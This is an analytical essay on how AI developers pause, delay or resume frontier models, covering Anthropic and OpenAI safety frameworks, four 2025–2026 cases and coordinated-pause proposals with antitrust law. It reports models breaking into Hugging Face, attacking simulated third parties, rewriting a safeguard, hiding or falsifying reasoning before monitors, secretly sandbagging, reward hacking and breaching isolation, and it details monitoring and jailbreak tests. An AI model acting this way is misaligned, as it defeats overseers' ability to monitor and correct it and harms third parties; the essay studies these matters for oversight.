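A hypothetical example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a model is over a threshold and, if it is, a 2 percent chance that releasing it without new safeguards causes a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $4 billion, so a pause that costs the company $1 billion would be well worth it for society. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss from carrying on is $400 million, so it expects to save $600 million by finding the evidence inconclusive. If the required response cost only $100 million, declaring the threshold crossed would be in the company's interest.

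This incentive can influence even honest managers. When a result is ambiguous, they can sincerely prefer the reading that lets work continue, or keep asking for one more test. They can also change the threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, the developer of Grok, put specific thresholds in a draft framework and left them out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them, but outsiders could not rule it out.

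Anthropic acted more cautiously than the incentive would suggest in May 2025, when it adopted stronger protections against biological weapons without being sure that a model had crossed the threshold. It later described the costs as reasonable, which is consistent with a weak incentive to hold back. Acting would be harder if the company could not afford the response. By dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic made it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also made the admission less likely to stop anything.

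### Whether the promise was binding

Many people understood Anthropic's promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct this impression. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied" unilateral commitments. Critics replied that the original commitment was stronger than "implied" suggests.

Anthropic can partly answer by pointing to the exception for competitors, since its policy had never promised a pause in all circumstances. But Anthropic did not use the exception. It explained in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. It removed the promise because it expected to face that situation later. Critics can fairly object that a promise to stop offers little assurance if the company can withdraw it shortly before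 it becomes hard to keep.

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first, became more positive as they studied the new policy, and ended with a mixed verdict. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and rely on the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, as it did. They preferred the third option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

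Even so, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They also worried that other developers would weaken their own promises without issuing reports like Anthropic's new ones. They argued that if the problem is that rivals will not stop, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

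Williams and Freund are right that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody means to keep. But Anthropic could have replaced the promise with a smaller one it could keep, such as delaying any release by 60 days whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments, including minimum spending on safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

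### Choices in designing a stop

An automatic stop leaves managers less room to explain away a bad result, but it also halts work when the test is wrong. In the earlier example of a fairly accurate test, 60 percent of the alarms were false. Human judgement can correct such mistakes, but it brings commercial pressure back into the decision. A short automatic stop followed by a decision on whether to extend it seems better than either alone, provided that those who want to resume have to justify doing so. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works roughly like this for security alerts. OpenAI has no equivalent rule for a high score on a capability test, which goes first to the advisory group for interpretation.

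Companies also have to choose between a fixed standard and one that depends on what their rivals do. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is stricter than the second version of Anthropic's policy, which let the company act on a forecast of what a rival was about to do. But if several developers set their standards just above those of the least careful one, that company sets the level for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

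A fixed standard avoids this, but a company is more likely to abandon it when a rival pulls ahead. A company could compromise by letting rivals' behaviour affect how long a stop lasts, but not whether it begins. It would then have to stop and examine the danger even if it later decided that waiting longer would do no good.

Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for outside bodies, rather than the companies themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For automated research, it recommends controls strong enough to restrict even a company's own chief executive. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

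Outsiders have less to gain from a release, but they need enough access and time to judge the evidence, and METR's reviews show that both can be hard to get. Neither company's framework gives an independent evaluator the power to block a model. Anthropic comes closest to an outside check by requiring its board and its oversight trust to both approve the risk report when it justifies going ahead partly by comparing its models' risks with those of its rivals.

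## What happened when evaluations fired, and how stops were lifted

In each of the four main cases of 2025 and 2026, the company that built the model decided how concerned to be, what to withhold and when it had done enough. How much it withheld depended largely on whether its safeguards were ready when the concern arose.

### Biology alarms in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. Its policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic had released all its earlier models at level 2. At that level, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded the models against opportunistic theft. Level 3 meant defending against sophisticated non-state attackers.

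Anthropic had to move up to level 3 if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company could not yet tell whether the model was far enough below one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed level 3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the EA Forum, cites a TIME article reporting that evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

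Anthropic added classifiers that blocked dangerous exchanges as they happened, and it exempted some users from the blocking. It ran more powerful classifiers after the exchanges to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company also limited outgoing traffic to keep an intruder from copying the whole model.

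Nothing stopped, because the safeguards were ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on them when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. A company that starts early on safeguards that take a long time to build can respond with little disruption when an evaluation fires. But this case does not show whether Anthropic would have delayed Opus 4 for months if the classifiers had not been finished.

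OpenAI also prepared in advance. In June 2025, its models were approaching the High level for biology, at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned at the time to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. The listed measures do not include halting development or delaying a release.

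OpenAI still applies the High rating as a precaution. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the kind of evidence behind the rating. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and based the alarm level for each on human experts' scores. Because models now refuse many such questions, OpenAI also calculated a cautious score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Alarm level | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
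|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge usually gained only by practice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Three of the four tests fired, but the practical knowledge test fired only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI thinks that this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be saturated, and that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion. These results are weak evidence that Astra would make a beginner dangerous. They are enough for a High rating because OpenAI applies that rating when it cannot rule out the danger, and because the rating leads only to safeguards the company already has.

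### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a large increase in capabilities. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium that includes Amazon Web Services, so that members could strengthen existing software against the kind of attacks the model made possible. Anthropic announced no plans to sell the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, without also selling the model.

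In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 to be initially withheld from all public use. OpenAI had held GPT-2 back out of general caution, and it turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz thought the case for withholding Mythos was much more specific, because a public release would have let anyone with a credit card use it to find unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software.

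No threshold required this decision, because Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from its policy two months earlier. The system card says the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong post, took this to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter objected that Anthropic might only have meant that the danger was specific, not the general kind the policy was for. The post has the better case, because Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to keep its best model off the market, and a policy on catastrophic risk should probably have covered it.

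Development continued. While the public had no access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and other work in which it acted with some independence, according to Anthropic's risk report on the model.

The stop ended after about two months, when Anthropic released a new model in two forms in June instead of releasing Mythos Preview itself. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with members of Project Glasswing.

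### Astra, from doubt to release

OpenAI had a published threshold to apply to Astra. It evaluated the model in the first days of August 2026, concluded by the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and announced this the next day. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

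OpenAI also paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so this was a partial development stop. On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of training and testing jobs to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI also revealed that day that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

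OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold that day. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement.

OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and by the time of the announcement it already considered its safeguards good enough for release. The Critical finding therefore stopped almost nothing new. The evaluation had its effect earlier, while OpenAI was still unsure whether Astra was Critical. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, its staff could have spent most of August using a Critical model under the old security rules.

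The large run was meant for future versions of Astra, so holding it back delayed those versions rather than the model OpenAI was about to sell. The release stop delayed that model.

### How OpenAI settled on Critical

Standard tests could not settle whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which includes breaking into many well-protected systems without human help. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory.

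OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate assessment, experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

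Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI had some room to argue that Astra fell short of its definition. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which by then no longer required a long delay.

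### Two triggers in one summer

Much of what OpenAI paused that summer had more to do with a July incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, than with the August evaluation. Astra was not involved in the break-in. The table separates the effects of the two events as far as OpenAI's statements allow.

| What OpenAI held back | What led to it |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
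| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some training of Astra | The break-in |
| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Both |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | The evaluation |
| Astra's release | Mainly the evaluation |

OpenAI's explanations changed slightly. On 18 August it gave both events as reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it said more precisely that the two-week pause had come after the break-in and was meant to strengthen its training systems. Neither statement gives the exact dates of the pause.

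The two triggers also overlapped inside OpenAI, which promised in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* to take its review of the break-in to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, the same bodies that deal with evaluation results. A source told Axios that the break-in had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

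Without the break-in, OpenAI would probably still have delayed Astra's release, because its framework required stronger safeguards first. It is much less clear that OpenAI would have paused reinforcement learning on other models. The break-in may also have shortened the later delay, since OpenAI had already been improving its isolation and monitoring for more than two weeks when the evaluation fired. The Astra case is therefore good evidence that an evaluation can delay a release, but weaker evidence that one can halt training.

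### The evidence for letting Astra out

To lift the stops, OpenAI had to show that customers could not easily use Astra for attacks, and that Astra would not attack anyone on its own during development or after release. It relied on tests of refusals and unauthorised actions, monitoring, and stronger isolation.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts seeking help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. AI attackers wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise a familiar attacker's style. Even so, someone who picked ten of the attempts at random would have about a 59 percent chance that at least one would work against Astra (1 − 0.915^10).

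That calculation leaves out the classifiers and account checks that surround the model in public use. Four private companies attacked the full system with more information than an ordinary user would have, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company then added protections against them. This evidence supports selling Astra to the public, but it has little bearing on whether a training run is safe, because a model can cause harm in training without anyone asking it to.

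**Unauthorised actions.** OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. It used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the test its models had been taking during the break-in, and planted a tempting target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the planted target in about 55 percent of runs, while Astra never did. The result is more convincing because OpenAI had not trained Astra on copies of this situation, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks.

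The UK AI Security Institute tested the same tendency differently, with less reassuring results. It gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12 percent, Astra went beyond the task and attacked simulated third parties, for example by inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted into a software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the situation was simulated, and the institute did not know how far this explained Astra's behaviour.

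The two results are compatible, because Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone without learning to stay within a task whose limits are unclear. A developer that ran only the first test would have seen a rate of zero and might have concluded that it had solved the problem. The second result suggests that clear instructions help a great deal, but people have to remember to give them.

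OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, to see what Astra would have done. Monitors flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked for an emergency change, and Astra rewrote a safeguard that would have blocked the change. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. The replay was good evidence that Astra behaved better than the model before it, but OpenAI still had to plan for some bad behaviour.

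Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. It showed signs of recognising them in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so open awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

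**Monitoring.** No test could show that Astra would always behave, so OpenAI also needed a way to catch misbehavior. Before the break-in, it did not monitor all the training and testing in which models used tools. It now monitors all such training and testing of Astra. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems that examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Resuming therefore brings a lasting cost, which a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to reduce later.

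The monitors are good at catching conspicuous actions. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted target, a monitor that could see everything caught every successful attack. But Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor did. Among reasoning passages of similar length, it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 61 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrote less when told that its reasoning was being watched, even without an instruction to hide anything.

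Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, was the hardest thing to detect. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to sandbag a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged secretly. It had seen no sign that Astra sandbagged without being told to, but future evaluations are less trustworthy because sandbagging could go undetected.

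**Isolation.** The last safeguard works regardless of the model's goals or output. OpenAI now runs model-written code in stricter isolation and has arranged its networks so that breaking into one part should not be enough to reach the internet. It also encrypts saved copies of Astra and continuously uses models to attack its own defences. These measures directly address the weakness behind the July break-in, and they would limit the damage even if the alignment tests had been misleading.

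A model this good at hacking could also break through the isolation around it. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges involving software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra broke through in 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. OpenAI says it does not rely on this software alone, because further barriers surround it. That is a reasonable design, but when the company announced that it had restarted the large run, it said only that the new requirements were in place and gave no results from tests of the complete set of barriers.

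OpenAI weighed all this evidence itself, and its leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside testers supplied some of the least flattering results, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. But it published the full system card on the day of the release, so other experts could not examine the evidence beforehand. On 9 September, six days after the release, it revised the card to stress that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere, a warning that would have been more useful before the decision.

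### Stopped, delayed or released on new terms

The four cases are easier to compare side by side.

| Case | What fired | What stopped | How long | What allowed release | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger protections | Nothing | No delay | Safeguards prepared in advance | Classifiers and tighter security |
| OpenAI and biology, 2025 | Models approached, then reached, a precautionary High rating | No announced stop | No announced delay | Safeguards prepared as models approached the level | More safeguards, testing and security |
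| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A jump in hacking ability, with no formal threshold | General release | About two months | A new model in two forms | Full abilities for trusted partners only |
| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Release, and internal work below the new security standard | 27 days for the release, longer for some internal work | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient | Advanced cyber abilities for vetted users only |

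In all four cases the company changed the terms of release. In two it also delayed the release, and in one it halted part of the development, soon after a serious accident. No company gave up on a type of model as a result. There are only four cases, all known mainly from what the companies chose to publish, so the pattern could easily change. But it fits the frameworks' purpose of making developers add safeguards and then letting them continue.

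The new terms put the ability that had caused the alarm largely out of reach for most customers. OpenAI tested how often Astra completed requests to build a demonstration attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 percent of them with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

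The delays were short compared with the pace of progress. Astra was still unreleased when the evaluation fired, so the evaluation could have delayed its release by at most 27 days. If abilities double every 3.6 months, 27 days is about a quarter of the doubling time. That was enough time to test refusals and move work to more secure systems, but not to run a laboratory trial like the one Active Site ran in biology, or to make much progress on the problem that the chain of thought is becoming less useful as a warning.

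OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not join the pause. Four days before OpenAI described its pause in training, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its August risk report. Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2, but this was not because of an alarm. The company told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory versions it did not mean to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up the two companies' positions as "neither is stopping".

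People disagreed about how encouraging the pause was. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought it was a good sign and a possible model for others, because developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety rather than wait for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety organisation Fathom, considered it a sincere effort but expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. He thought more researchers would have left OpenAI without the pause.

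Toner is right that a fixed period would be arbitrary. But in August OpenAI did not publish thresholds for refusals, unauthorised actions or monitoring failures that Astra had to meet. Outsiders can see that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they cannot tell whether it met a standard OpenAI had set before seeing the results.

### Models that staff doubt they can release

In all four cases, the companies were able, within weeks or months, to build safeguards they considered adequate. By November 2026, many of their employees doubted that this would remain true. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible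 to contain or control in internal tests.

The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which can include bypassing safeguards. They said the most advanced internal models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the monitors. This would be a worse problem than what OpenAI measured in Astra, whose ability to evade monitors appeared mainly when testers encouraged it.

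Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and said they had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

The two dozen anonymous sources may not represent thousands of employees, since people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter, and Mills gives no test scores that outsiders could check. But the sources know about models that outsiders can't test, and their main worries match the direction of OpenAI's published results. The unreleased models are clearly well ahead of the public ones. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

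OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The warning is a good answer to the proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

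Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. This development stop came earlier in a model's life than anything OpenAI had paused for Astra. Mills does not report which model it was, how long the delay lasted or whether a test result prompted it.

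## Getting other developers to stop as well

If one company stops and its rivals reach the same dangerous ability a few weeks later, the stop has mainly changed who gets there first. Anthropic made this point in June 2026, in an essay on AI systems that build their successors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the company thought was missing. One company's evaluation can stop dangerous work everywhere only if other developers stop too, and each has to believe that the rest will.

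### Two companies that would both rather stop

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, must each decide in secret whether to stop or carry on. The invented numbers in the table show how good each outcome would be for each company, counting both profit and safety.

| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A carries on | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

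Both companies do best if both stop, and neither would gain by cheating. But a company that stops alone gets nothing. If A thinks there is a chance p that B will stop, then stopping is worth 6p to A on average, and carrying on is worth 5p + 2(1 − p). Stopping is better only if p is above two-thirds, so if each company thinks the other is 60 percent likely to stop, both will carry on.

Verification makes stopping first less risky. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching a company that secretly carries on, early enough for the other to restart without falling behind. If they catch it, both companies end up with 2. Stopping while the other carries on is now worth 1 on average instead of 0, and carrying on while the other stops is worth 3.5 instead of 5. Stopping is now the better choice for a company that thinks the other is more than about 29 percent likely to stop.

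The real incentives may be worse than those in the example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a game in which each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does. The example would fit this description if a company that carried on alone got 8 instead of 5. Trust would then not be enough, because even a company that was certain its rival would stop would get 8 by carrying on and only 6 by stopping. Inspectors with a 50 percent chance of catching it would reduce the 8 to an average of 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by stopping. The chance of detection has to be above one-third for stopping to be the better choice.

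These figures assume that inspectors work quickly and that the honest company can respond. If inspectors take three months to find a secret training run, the cheater keeps three months of progress.

### How long a company can stop alone

A company that is ahead can afford to stop alone for a while. If its rivals keep up their pace and it makes no progress during the stop, then

lead after the stop = lead before the stop − length of the stop

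A company that stops development stays ahead only if the stop is shorter than its lead. A company that is three months ahead keeps about half its lead if it stops for six weeks, but ends up a month behind if it stops for four months.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's statement that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A leader that needs six months to build safeguards will therefore probably have to resume development before they are finished or let a competitor pass it. A company in second place has no lead to use for building safeguards.

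The rule overstates the loss from a partial stop, because some of the work continues, and a release stop need not reduce a developer's technical lead at all. The loss is larger than the rule implies if customers or researchers leave during the stop and do not come back. If several companies stop together, they keep their positions relative to one another but still lose ground to developers outside the arrangement, including those in China.

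### A pause that one company's test would start everywhere

In their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed five steps by which one company's test result could stop work at several companies.

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models it has already released and stops publishing related research.
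3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this should perhaps be harder to meet than the original test.

If OpenAI's doubts about Astra in August 2026 had counted as a failed test, the scheme would have required Anthropic and Google DeepMind to halt work on similar models and restrict any already in use. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's trusted partners were using by then, would have been an obvious candidate for restriction. But Alaga and Schuett left open how to decide whether two models are similar. They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power, much of which companies keep secret.

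The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who runs it.

| Version | Who triggers the pause | Who verifies it | Who ends it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure | Nobody, though employees may blow the whistle | Each developer for itself | Money or prestige outweighs the pressure |
| Agreement between developers | The developer whose model fails an outside test, by notifying the others | The other developers | The developers together | A company pays the penalty and carries on |
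| Shared auditor | The auditor, by notifying every developer | The auditor | The auditor | Developers refuse to give one auditor so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator, by alerting the others after the developer reports a failed test, as the law requires | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Lawmakers act too slowly, or the regulator is too lenient |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what happens now. Developers publish their results, outsiders raise concerns, and public pressure is supposed to make developers pause. This approach needs no contract or new law, but a company can avoid the pressure by running weak tests or publishing little. Astra's case was a fairly good trial of the approach, because OpenAI published its alarming result. A week later, Anthropic said its own models did not require a pause.

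Developers could agree to pause by signing a contract with penalties for breaking it, and independent arbitrators would settle disputes. Courts often cannot or will not force a company to keep such a promise, so the penalty has to be larger than the profit from breaking it. As a variation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could make pausing a condition of membership.

Alaga and Schuett favoured the shared auditor as a compromise between what would be best for society and what companies might accept, though they thought the law should eventually require pausing. The auditor would apply the same tests to every developer and have enough access to check, at least in part, whether developers had stopped. It could also check that the model a company released was the one it had submitted for testing, for example by comparing their digital fingerprints. This check matters because OpenAI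 had outside evaluators test one version of GPT-4 and released another.

However, it would be hard to keep the scheme to a single auditor, because auditing is profitable and developers have a reason to prefer a lenient firm. With several auditors, developers would also have to agree on what counts as failing across different tests. Auditors would have their own reason to be lenient, since one that halted its client's business might be sued over the lost profit.

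False alarms are a more basic problem, because in a coordinated pause one company's false alarm stops every company. Suppose five developers each test a harmless model, and each test has a 15 percent chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier example. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56 percent, so each round of testing would probably stop all five companies unnecessarily. Requiring an independent second test to confirm the first would cut this to about 11 percent. Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold for a pause, partly because it would be so intrusive, and the chance of false alarms is also a reason for one. But a higher threshold or a second test would also make it more likely that a dangerous model is missed.

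Some false alarms might be deliberate. A leading developer could trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind could do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hoped that open testing and protection for whistleblowers would deter this. They also worried that developers would keep improving their methods on small models during a pause and then make a sudden jump when they could train large ones again.

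Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a developer should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But having developers scrutinise one another was among the least popular proposals in the survey. Agreement that a company should respond to its own test is therefore weak evidence that companies would accept a stop because of someone else's.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

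American competition law makes the second and third versions risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group, and a joint pause is an agreement to hold back products.

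*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the antitrust risk of each version of the scheme. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because a company that decides for itself to stop has made no agreement. A contract to pause carries a considerable risk that a court would find it illegal per se. A legal requirement to pause carries no risk, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors.

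The shared auditor is harder to judge. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust specialists, hoped developers could avoid the problem by each signing a separate agreement with a third party. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. An independent auditor and objective tests might help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.

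Verification increases the legal risk. In the example with two companies, a joint stop became possible because each could detect and respond to cheating by the other. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would also use commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for cheating to prove that an agreement existed. A vague understanding would be safer in court, but the companies would be much less likely to keep to it.

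The companies might not win even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by evaluations, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

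Government guidance could reduce the risk. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, explain when they would judge a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason. The agencies had already opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. But guidance would not bind state attorneys general, and both they and customers could still sue. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the risk, though Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants any protection to be narrow enough that they cannot use it to cover ordinary collusion.

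### The lawsuit and the dispute over a waiver

Customers sued within a week of the companies first publicly supporting a slower pace. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for one, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed it the same day. On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) says the alleged harm fell on paid subscribers.

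The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

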